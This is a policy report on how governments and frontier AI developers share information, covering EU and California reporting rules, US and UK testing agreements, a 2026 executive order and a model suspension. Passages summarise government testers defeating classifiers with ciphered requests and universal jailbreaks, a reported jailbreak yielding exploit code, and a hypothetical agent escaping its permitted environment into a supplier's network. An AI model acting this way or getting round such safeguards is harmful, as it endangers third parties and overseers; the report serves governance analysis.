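# Flexible and fixed arrangements for sharing information between governments and frontier AI developers

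## What governments and AI developers share, and which terms can be fixed

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful of companies build them, and governments rely largely on those companies to learn what the models can do and what has gone wrong with them. In the United States and the United Kingdom, government institutes test models under agreements they negotiate with each developer. The European Union and California legally require developers to report certain facts to an authority. A US executive order of June 2026 provides for a voluntary scheme in which federal agencies see some models early.

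Officials, companies and researchers disagree about how much of this information sharing a written rule should settle in advance. In a flexible arrangement, officials and developers decide case by case what the developer shares, when, and what happens as a result. A fixed rule sets those terms beforehand. Most real regimes combine the two.

### Why officials depend on developers

A developer trains a model, tests it and often has its own staff use it before releasing it. Belfield (2024) points out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that frontier training relies on large, visible and expensive infrastructure, so outsiders who track data centre construction and chip sales can estimate how big a model the infrastructure's owner could train. They can't tell from this what the model will be able to do, and even the developer often finds out only after training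 or release. Several governments' rules therefore use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, as a stand-in for capability. Before such rules, Belfield writes, governments learned of a new model when its developer announced it, unless the company had chosen to tell them earlier.

Training compute is also a loose guide to what a model can do. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, note that a developer can raise a model's effective capabilities far beyond what its training compute suggests by using more computation each time the model runs. The paper covers models that developers use for their own sensitive work, such as AI research or maintaining their infrastructure. Outsiders can use only some of these models. The paper reports that Anthropic used its Mythos Preview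 model widely inside the company during the later stages of the model's development, and that staff estimated an average fourfold gain in their productivity. Customers, independent testers and journalists can examine a released model, but by default they have no access to one that stays inside the company.

Governments sometimes get access to AI models before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body, had completed more than 40 evaluations by 5 May 2026, some of them on leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The developers had agreed to provide those models for testing.

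### Six kinds of information

The least a developer can share is notice that it is training a model, such as a letter stating that a training run has started and will pass the legal threshold in March. Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 52*. Developers can give this early notice because they allocate computing power well before a run begins, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*. Officials learn from the notice that a model exists and roughly how large it is.

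Access to the model itself lets governments find things out on their own. A developer might open an account for government testers a month before launch, or install a copy on a classified network. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed. They do this because a model that refuses to write an attack program gives testers little evidence of whether it could write one.

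A developer can also keep the model and send its test results, such as a finding that the model broke into seven of ten practice networks without help. Officials then need fewer experts and less equipment, but they rely on the developer's choice of tests and on how hard its staff tried to bring out the model's abilities. The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers can sign to show compliance with the AI Act, calls for developers to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report before putting a model on the market. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), the report covers the model's characteristics and the developer's work to assess and reduce its risks.

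Descriptions of safeguards and security cover how developers try to prevent misuse of a model, including which programs screen users' requests, who can access the files that hold the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and what staff do when an alarm goes off. In a case described by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave CAISI and the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) non-public versions of their classifiers, the programs that do the screening. Government testers found ways around them, including requests written in cipher and "universal jailbreaks", which defeat the safeguards across many different requests. The companies used the findings to strengthen their defences. Attackers could use the same details, so Charnock and colleagues separate a developer's general methods for training good behaviour, which it can describe with little risk, from its specific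 monitoring set-up, which they would send only to regulators and trusted outside reviewers through secure channels.

Reporting on how developers use their own models internally is newer. For example, a model might write code for its successor for hours without anyone checking the work. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report which tasks their internal models perform, whether the models typically run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. California's SB 53 and the EU Code both call for some reporting on internal use, but the researchers find that neither specifies what a developer should disclose. They also acknowledge that, under their proposal, an official without access to the internal systems would have little means of checking the report, and a developer could understate the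 risk.

Incident reports are notices that a model has caused, or nearly caused, a defined kind of harm, such as an AI agent wiping a hospital's records. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that governments can pool reports from developers and users to narrow the gap between what industry and officials know, and to coordinate the response. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

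### The six terms of an arrangement

Any arrangement for sharing information has six terms: trigger, content, timing, recipient, permitted use and consequence. Its drafters can decide separately whether to fix each term or leave it open.

The trigger is the fact that brings a model or an event under the arrangement. SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A developer can therefore work out before training starts whether its model will qualify. The US executive order of June 2026 directs officials to build a classified test of cyber capability, and the director of the National Security Agency then determines which models count as "covered frontier models" (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026).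 The EU sets a numerical threshold, but a developer whose model passes it may argue that the model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model on other criteria.

Rules on what to report and when often start out flexible and become fixed later. Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, requires developers to report "relevant information" about serious incidents "without undue delay". These phrases don't list what to report or set a deadline, but the Code of Practice does both. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), a first report is due within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident ends. The developer must cover the timeline,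 the harm, the people affected, the model's role and the root cause, among other things. In November 2025 the Commission added a template with set fields, as Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* records.

A deadline also needs a starting point. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report an incident after they discover it, so a developer that looks less carefully for incidents may be able to report them later.

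An arrangement can name the office that receives a report or let the developer choose a suitable recipient. Under California's SB 53, developers report ordinary incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. When an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the law sets a shorter deadline of 24 hours but requires only that the developer inform an "appropriate" authority, such as the police.

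Permitted use covers whether officials may publish the information, pass it to other agencies, or rely on it in an enforcement case. SB 53 exempts the reports from the state's public-records law but lets officials forward incident reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government after considering trade secrets and security. The executive order calls for "appropriate" confidentiality, use and nondisclosure requirements and leaves agencies to write them.

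The consequence is what follows from sharing or failing to share. Once a developer gives notice under Article 52, its model legally counts as one with systemic risk and carries extra duties, unless the developer persuades the Commission otherwise. An evaluation by CAISI leads to feedback and, in NIST's words, "voluntary product improvements". The Commission says that an incident report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm act legal, in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, doubts whether this will hold in practice. A company that expects its report to be used as evidence against it has good reason to write as little as the rule allows.

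Some published promises fix almost no terms. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's framework, under which the company will "aim to share relevant information with appropriate government authorities" if the company itself judges that a model poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The passage sets no deadline and lists information that the company "may" include. The assessors gave the framework 50% on this point and asked for more precision.

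### Flexible or fixed, voluntary or mandatory

An arrangement is voluntary if a developer may lawfully decline to take part, whatever the terms are for those who do. People often use "flexible" to mean "voluntary" and "fixed" to mean "mandatory", but these are separate distinctions, and all four combinations exist.

| | Open terms | Fixed terms |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary** | CAISI's testing agreements, which the parties drafted with "flexibility" to respond to advances in AI (NIST) | The EU Code of Practice: a developer may decline to sign, but a signatory owes incident reports within 2 to 15 days (Future of Life Institute) |
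| **Mandatory** | Article 55 of the EU AI Act: "relevant information" on serious incidents, "without undue delay" (Mishcon de Reya) | SB 53's incident reports: due to a named state office within 15 days of discovery (AGORA) |

The Code of Practice does not fit neatly into its cell in the table. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that the Code is a voluntary tool for complying with binding rules. If a developer of a model with systemic risk follows neither the Code nor a European harmonised standard, it must show the Commission another adequate way of meeting the same obligations. It can refuse the Code's deadlines, but it must still report without undue delay.

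The executive order of June 2026 is harder to classify as flexible or fixed. Participation is voluntary, and the text rules out reading the scheme as a basis for mandatory licensing. Agencies may have access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release the model to other trusted partners, but this is a maximum, so a developer that offers five days stays within it. The scheme's trigger depends on an official's determination. TechTarget questions whether participation is truly voluntary, since a company that sells to federal agencies, or is bidding for their contracts, may not feel free to refuse.

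Even SB 53 has a flexible clause. Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use "every three months or pursuant to another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies. Because the duty is binding but its schedule is partly up to the developer, it makes more sense to classify individual terms as fixed or flexible than to classify whole laws that way.

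### One model under two arrangements

Suppose a fictional company, Alder, trains a large model and releases it later the same year, acting in good faith in both of the following cases. In the first, it has a short agreement with a government institute to discuss models of interest, arrange each test as it comes up, and keep the results confidential. In the second, a rule requires Alder to give notice within two weeks of starting any training run above 10^26 operations, submit a form on internal use every quarter, give government testers access to the release version for the 30 days before launch, file its test results and a description of its safeguards at launch, and report defined incidents within 15 days.

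Alder starts training the model in January. Under the agreement, there is nothing to discuss yet, and officials know only what Alder's staff happen to mention on a call, if anything. Under the rule, officials receive a notice before the end of the month, so they know that the model is coming and how large it will be. Neither Alder nor the officials know anything about its abilities yet.

Training ends in May, and Alder's testers discover that the model can find and exploit software flaws unaided, which nobody had predicted. Under the agreement, Alder's head of safety calls the institute that week, so officials learn the most important fact about the model. Under the rule, no report is due in May, so officials know only what they knew in January.

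In June, Alder's engineers start using the model to work on the code for its successor. Officials working under the agreement don't know this, because the institute's conversations with Alder have all been about hacking and no one has thought to ask about internal use. Officials working under the rule receive the quarterly form in early July and learn from it which tasks the model performs and how much of its work a person reviews, though they cannot check the figures. The form has no line for hacking skill, because the people who wrote it did not foresee that skill.

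Government testing takes place in August. The institute asks for and receives a version without safeguards, and spends three weeks testing it on software exploitation. Its testers find that the model is better at this than Alder had realised, so for a while officials know more about this ability than the developer does. Then a competitor announces a launch, and Alder brings its own forward, which cuts the last week of testing. Under the rule, the testers keep all 30 days, but they run a prescribed list of tests on the release version, which refuses many of the requests. They can compare the scores with those of every other developer, but they learn less about what the model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. At launch, Alder submits a written report on test results and safeguards, using the same headings that every developer has to use.

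In October, a month after launch, a customer's AI agent built on the model leaves its permitted environment and enters a supplier's network. Alder's staff notice within two hours and shut it down, and no one is harmed. Under the agreement, Alder might give officials a full account that evening, with logs. But if the head of safety who used to call them has left the company, they might hear nothing. Under the rule, the event does not count as an incident, so Alder does not have to report it. If the agent had disabled a hospital, the rule would have required Alder to file a report within 15 days, with the same fields as any other developer's.

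The comparison would change if Alder had wanted to hide what its testers found in May. It could have stayed silent under the agreement without legal penalty, but under the rule it would have had to disclose the result at launch or file a false report. The comparison would also change if Alder had built an equally capable model with slightly less than 10^26 operations. The rule would then not have required it to disclose anything at any stage, but the institute could still have asked for information.

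### Three positions

Supporters of flexible arrangements argue that models change faster than anyone can write rules for them, and that developers share more with officials who can adapt the terms and keep information confidential. Supporters of fixed rules argue that governments need timely and comparable information from every developer, including reluctant ones, and that only a written duty will produce it. Supporters of a mixture want the law to fix the duty to report, the deadline and the recipient, and want officials to be able to revise details such as tests and thresholds as models change.

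## The case for flexible arrangements and the testing agreements built on it

When CAISI announced agreements with three more developers in May 2026, its parent institute, NIST, said they were drafted flexibly so that officials could "rapidly respond to continued AI advancements". Passing or amending a law may take a year or more, while a testing team can change its plans in an afternoon if the developer agrees. When a model turns out to be unexpectedly good at something, as Alder's was, the team can start testing that ability at once.

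### Rules for risks that nobody understands yet

US agencies faced this kind of problem in 2026, after several incidents in which AI agents acted outside their instructions. The federal definition of a cybersecurity incident concerns harm to a computer system or its information, so it fits badly when the AI system causes the harm, for example by making a payment that nobody authorised. On 16 October, CAISI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices with a definition for such cases, which they call "control incidents", according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*. If an agent obeys instructions that an outsider has hidden in material it reads, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not count those actions themselves as a control incident.

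The practices are not binding, so the agencies did not need a vote in Congress for any of this, and no developer has to report a control incident under them.

Officials may also not know what to ask. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky (2024) argued that because people understand the main risks poorly, early rules may be badly designed and obstruct progress, but that research could take decades to mature. He proposed that companies develop risk management as they develop products, by releasing an early version, noticing what goes wrong and revising it. His example was the "if-then commitment", a company's promise to put certain safeguards in place if its model proves capable of something dangerous. Many of these promises were vague and thinly justified, which Karnofsky thought acceptable in a first attempt.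 He wanted policymakers to encourage quick revision instead of choosing between detailed regulation and waiting.

Karnofsky was writing about how companies manage risk. His argument extends to what companies tell governments only if officials learn what to ask by working with the models. That is plausible for a testing team that sees one model after another, but less so for officials who only hold occasional meetings. Karnofsky also suggested that critics check how often companies revise their frameworks, and whether they list open questions and eventually resolve them. The same checks work for a testing agreement. If testers never write down what they have learned, or the parties never change the terms, they gain little from leaving the terms open.

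Juan Londoño, a technology analyst at the libertarian think tank the Cato Institute, objects to fixed rules more broadly. Writing in the Washington Examiner in 2026, he urged the Trump administration to avoid "rigid rules that could smother a fast-moving technology" before people fully understand its benefits. He argued that officials who abandon their light-touch approach now are likely to regulate even more harshly once more powerful models arrive.

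His objection bears more on licences and release bans than on reporting. A company that has to tell the government about an incident within 15 days can keep building and selling its model in the meantime, though it has to pay staff to write the report. Londoño also doesn't defend every voluntary scheme. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) welcomed the voluntary accord that the White House and leading developers had signed in September, but found that it left questions about frontier AI unanswered. In August he had complained in the Cato Institute's *Cato’s Londoño* that a voluntary testing framework the public could not read would reassure nobody. Officials can publish a scheme's current terms while keeping it voluntary and revising it whenever they like.

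### Candour

In October 2026, Jay Clayton, the US director of national intelligence, called for a "candid and comprehensive" dialogue between companies and government that would keep officials informed at each step without holding developers back, as MeriTalk (2026) reports. President Trump had recently also put him in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Talks were still going on in December. Members of the task force met six companies on December 3 to discuss how to carry out the September accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

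The argument from candour is that people inside a company may share more with the government if reporting a problem can't start an investigation. Suppose a head of safety sees an alarming test result. If reporting it could start an investigation, she will probably go to the lawyers first, and they will cut the report down to what the rule requires. If it leads only to joint work with government testers, she can call them the same day and mention suspicions she can't yet support. The doubts about whether the EU will treat incident reports as admissions of wrongdoing show that companies think about this risk.

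Developers have shared a good deal of information that no law required. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary work that began with consultations and grew into continuing access for government teams at various stages of a model's development. According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, the company gave these teams non-public configurations of its systems, internal security information and early safeguards, as well as classifier data, which a statute drafted in 2023 would probably not have listed.

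Anthropic had its own reasons to be open, though. It received free help from specialists, and it cited expertise in cybersecurity and intelligence analysis as something the governments contribute. It is easier for a company to be candid about a technical problem that officials can help fix than about embarrassing news they can do nothing useful with, such as a finding that staff ignored the company's own safety procedures. The cooperation on safeguards is therefore weak evidence of how companies handle news of the second kind.

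An agreement without penalties doesn't protect a developer from the rest of the government either. CIO Dive reports that in March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a security risk, although the company was already working with CAISI. Nick Patience, an analyst at the consultancy Futurum, took this as proof that the government can punish a supplier whose ethics clash with national security demands. CIO Dive does not suggest that the department used anything Anthropic had told CAISI. But a company deciding how much to tell one office has to consider what another might do with the information. A written limit on how officials may use it would protect candour better than goodwill does.

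Clayton seems to prefer open conversation about what models can do and firmer duties once they have caused harm. In the same interview he said the public wants government to be "the cop on the beat", and MeriTalk reports that his task force is considering mandatory incident reporting.

AI developers hold mixed positions too. OpenAI defends CAISI's role in testing while also supporting legislation. In *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published in June 2026, the company accepts that governments need to see how frontier capabilities are developing and need institutions able to evaluate them. In *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, it asks for a stronger CAISI, for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems, and for Congress to build on existing state laws.

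### Few companies and little time

Frontier AI has few developers, so a small government team can get to know each company well and negotiate with it individually. After the May 2026 announcement, all five major US frontier developers were giving the Commerce Department early access to unreleased systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government. Aaron Cooper of the Business Software Alliance, an industry group, was among those who welcomed the agreements, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026).

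The count of five depends on which developers qualify as major. NIST names no agreement with any Chinese developer or with Meta, which later signed the White House accord. CAISI has still tested Chinese models. It found that a DeepSeek model lagged in accuracy, security and cost efficiency, Nextgov/FCW reports. In July 2026, CAISI and UK AISI evaluated Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, according to a letter to the Commerce Department from Khanna (2026), a Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with China. But without an agreement, officials can't count on seeing such models early or getting versions without safeguards.

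A small number of companies makes negotiation feasible, but it doesn't give the government much to bargain with. The US committee on foreign investment, CFIUS, also negotiates terms case by case with private companies. A former CFIUS staff member explains in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the committee has legal authority to address the national security risks of a foreign investment, and that by law its agreements must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. He contrasts this with the September accord, which doesn't legally compel the signatories to do anything. CAISI's agreements are about as flexible as those of CFIUS, but a company that walks away from CAISI doesn't face the legal consequences it would face with CFIUS. It risks mainly the displeasure of a government that may also be a customer.

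Several people in and around the Trump administration worry most about delay. The investor David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment and hinder innovation regardless of who ran it, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* (June 2026). Khanna estimates that Chinese models may be only three to six months behind the leading American ones. If so, a compulsory 30-day wait before every release would use up a sixth to a third of that lead.

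The calculation assumes that everything else stops during the wait. In practice, a developer can prepare the launch, use the model internally and work on its successor while officials test, so it would lose less than calculated. Most reporting duties involve no wait at all. Flexible reviews can also be slow. The same article cites analysts who thought the voluntary process in the June 2026 executive order could disrupt companies' release plans if security officials considered a model risky. A developer that needs the government's goodwill might find a firm deadline for officials to finish more useful than flexibility.

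### How the US agreements work

The US government announced its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, on 29 August 2024. Each was a memorandum of understanding that set up a framework for the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, to get access to the company's major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The memoranda are not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*).

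The two companies signed while they faced the prospect of compulsory rules. Reuters reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) that California's legislators were about to vote, perhaps that same week, on a bill to regulate AI development broadly. Reuters doesn't claim that the bill prompted the agreements. But companies may find a voluntary arrangement more attractive when they expect the alternative to be a law. If so, the threat of fixed rules would explain part of flexibility's apparent success.

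The Trump administration kept the agreements but changed their purpose. In June 2025 Lutnick renamed the institute and complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The institute would still evaluate models and make voluntary agreements with companies, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By May 2026 officials had renegotiated the agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that a Commerce Department spokesperson said both partnerships were continuing under updated memoranda. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined at the same time.

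NIST's two announcements describe the agreements only in outline. The table sets them against the six terms of an arrangement.

| Term | August 2024 (NIST) | May 2026 (NIST) |
|---|---|---|
| **Trigger** | "Major new models" | Frontier models, with no threshold given |
| **Content** | Access to models; joint research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce them | Access to models, often with safeguards reduced or removed; research on capabilities and security |
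| **Timing** | Before and after release, with no number of days | Before and after release, with no number of days |
| **Recipient** | The US AI Safety Institute, working closely with UK AISI on feedback | CAISI, with evaluators from across government |
| **Permitted use** | Not stated | Not stated, beyond informing the government about AI capabilities and international competition |
| **Consequence** | Feedback on possible safety improvements | Feedback and voluntary product improvements |

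A test begins when a developer gives CAISI a model. Testers need a version with reduced safeguards, and they also need the ordinary version if they want to measure how well its safeguards work. CAISI can bring in evaluators from other agencies, and the agreements support work in classified settings. Classified work matters for some national security questions because officials may need secret information to judge whether a model's answer about a weapon is correct.

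Evaluators across the government regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies convened by CAISI. The taskforce lets a small testing body draw on expertise it lacks, and a developer can deal with CAISI instead of negotiating with every interested agency. But it also means that more officials may see what a company shares, and NIST's announcements don't explain what limits apply to those officials.

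The agreements also cover assessment and research after release. Users may find new uses for a released model, and attackers may find ways around its safeguards, so pre-release test results can go out of date. NIST does not state how long the developer must keep providing access or whether an updated version counts as a new model.

The public also can't learn from the announcements whether a developer may refuse a particular test, how long CAISI keeps its results confidential, or what happens if testers find something dangerous days before a launch. According to the Hindustan Times article, White House officials later told CAISI to take down the May announcement.

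The change in wording between 2024 and 2026 shows how easily the parties can redirect such an agreement. The earlier text is mostly about safety. The later one is about national security and competition, and it leaves out UK AISI, although the two institutes still tested Kimi K3 together two months later. The administration didn't need approval from Congress to make the change. People who share its priorities will see this quick adaptation as an advantage, but it also meant that the old priorities lasted only as long as the officials who held them.

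### UK AISI and its access

The British government created what is now UK AISI in 2023. The institute routinely tests advanced models before release, on a voluntary basis, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*. Its US counterpart, CAISI, which the administration has since renamed, receives 10 million dollars a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026. UK AISI has no legal right to demand a model, so its staff and expertise are much of what it can offer developers in return for access.

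The AI Security Institute says its work on safeguards with developers is meant to give governments a better understanding of AI's risks and to help leading developers make their systems more secure. NIST's 2026 wording also includes government understanding and product improvements, but adds the state of international competition. The AI Security Institute is British and tests mostly American models, so it has little to gain from presenting its work as part of a race between countries.

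In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until US officials had tested them. Politico reported the request, according to Mint, and a British official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. A senior US official said the administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before American partners saw the models.

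Anthropic did not give UK AISI access to Claude Mythos 5.1, saying that only a set of US organisations could use it. According to Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the second time within a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model for testing. Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, acknowledged the lack of access in a letter to a parliamentary committee. He added that UK AISI still had early access to some of the most capable models and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. He attributed this access to "trusted relationships" with developers.

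Those relationships evidently still give the institute access, but they are with companies, and here a third party intervened. This could have happened even if UK AISI and Anthropic both still wanted to work together. The request concerned the order of testing, so UK AISI might still receive a model before launch if US officials finish in time. If they don't, it can test after release, but as eWeek notes, it will have missed the period when the developer can still change safeguards before launch.

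A British law might not have solved the problem. A law requiring companies to submit models before selling them in Britain wouldn't have covered a model available only to selected organisations in the United States. A broader law could have left Anthropic with conflicting demands from two governments. The episode counts against relying on voluntary access as a stable source of information, but it is weak evidence that a national law would have secured this model.

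### What the testing has produced

The agreements soon led to published results. In December 2024, less than four months after the US agreements, the American and British institutes released findings from their joint test of o1, then OpenAI's latest model. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* summarizes the exercise and gives selected findings from each area tested, and a longer technical report accompanies it. Outsiders could examine this work, which they can't do with a private briefing.

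In September 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both described security improvements they had made after government testing, including stronger defences that followed the attacks on their classifiers. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the work as part of the company's voluntary agreements with the two institutes. NIST credits the improvements to CAISI's research and evaluations with UK AISI. The companies and the institutes have reason to present the collaboration favourably, but they agree that government testers found weaknesses and that developers acted on them. No law required the companies to provide their systems or to fix what the testers found.

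This is good evidence that flexible access can make models safer. The testers were looking for ways past particular safeguards, and they could adjust their attacks as they learned how each one worked. A fixed list of tests would have suited the task badly. The evidence that access had to be voluntary is weaker, because a law could require a developer to give government testers access and still leave them free to decide what to try.

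Less of the record for 2026 is public, at least on the American side. UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and the joint evaluation of Kimi K3 in July covered the Chinese model's safeguards. But in June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the executive order, and the Associated Press found in November that it had not resumed. CAISI was still testing models internally, but outsiders can't tell whether its findings have led to further fixes or companies have ignored them.

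Even a full set of published evaluations would leave out the tests that never took place. A developer that turns down a request usually has no reason to announce it, and an institute that depends on developers' goodwill has a reason not to complain. The refusal over Mythos 5.1 became public through press reports and de Zoete's letter to Parliament. NIST counts more than 40 evaluations but doesn't say how many models CAISI asked for and didn't get, or how many it never heard about. The count therefore doesn't show whether CAISI has seen nearly every important American model or only the ones that companies were happy to show.

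## The United States review framework of 2026 and how it was used

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave federal agencies a second way to access unreleased models, in addition to CAISI's agreements. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), interprets the order as a response to the cybersecurity risks of frontier models. In April Anthropic had unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which can find complicated software flaws and develop ways to exploit them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the model has found thousands of such flaws. The order gave officials 60 days to build the new scheme, and two disputes over model releases began before they finished.

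### What the order provides

Under Section 3 of the order, as printed in the Federal Register, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) must set up a classified benchmarking process for cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework through which developers can show officials their models.

The director of the NSA decides the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others. The order names nobody else to apply the threshold to a particular model, so that decision presumably falls to the NSA too. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) considers it a significant choice to give an intelligence agency the lead in evaluating commercial AI. A developer can't run a secret test itself, so it has to ask officials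 for their assessments, which they share "as appropriate".

The framework is meant to let a developer ask whether a model it is still building will be covered. If the model will be covered, the government can have access to it for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners", not before the public launch. For example, if a company plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 September and to everyone else on 1 October, the government's access begins on 2 August at the earliest.

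Developers and officials choose the trusted partners together, which gives officials a say in who receives a company's product first. The order ties this early access to the defence of critical infrastructure. Defenders who get a model first can repair their systems before attackers have a comparable one. Elsewhere, the order directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities use covered models where appropriate.

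Agencies must write protections for developers' information that cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and "insider risk", the danger that someone with authorised access leaks or steals the model. Under a separate clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court against the government, so a company whose secrets an official mishandled would have to rely on another law or a contract.

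The closing clause of Section 3 bars officials from using that section to impose mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. It does not rule out licence requirements under other laws, because Section 5 preserves whatever authority those laws already give officials.

### The longer window in the May draft

Trump was due to sign an earlier version about two weeks before. He pulled it because he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and worried that it "could have been a blocker" to America's lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Earlier drafts set 90 days of early access, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). SiliconANGLE, citing Politico, gives "up to 90 days" before release, which would make it a maximum, like the 30 days in the signed order.

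Little else seems to have changed. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, describes the signed text as nearly identical to the leaked draft that Politico published on 22 May. The Washington Times found one new provision, on hiring cybersecurity specialists.

A 90-day wait would use up at least half of the American lead, by Khanna's estimate of that lead. That makes Trump's worry easier to understand, although a developer could have offered fewer days or none. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI called the signed order an important step and that Google also welcomed it.

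### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A week later, on Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general release. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Before the launch, Anthropic's staff, the US government, UK AISI and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The administration had also tried and failed to stop the release, according to an Axios report quoted by 9to5Mac.

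Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The company described it as a directive to suspend access by foreign nationals, but the wording published by Bloomberg and reposted by News Times (2026) imposes a licence requirement. Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Because the requirement took effect immediately and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans.

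The letter didn't explain the security concern. Anthropic said that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak. The company later traced the directive to a report by Amazon researchers, who had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw.

Officials gave a somewhat different account. One told Axios that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos. Mythos and Fable share a model, so this may be the same finding, but a bypass of Fable's safeguards would matter more because anyone could use Fable. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also said that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously when Amazon raised its concerns.

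Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), defended the decision before a House committee in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he declined to confirm or deny that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the action was based on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said this work belonged elsewhere in the department and pointed to CAISI. No other agencies had reviewed the letter, and he said none needed to.

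Anthropic argued that the finding was minor. In its tests, several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including its own Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all frontier developers. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, but the letter contained no technical findings that outsiders could compare with its tests.

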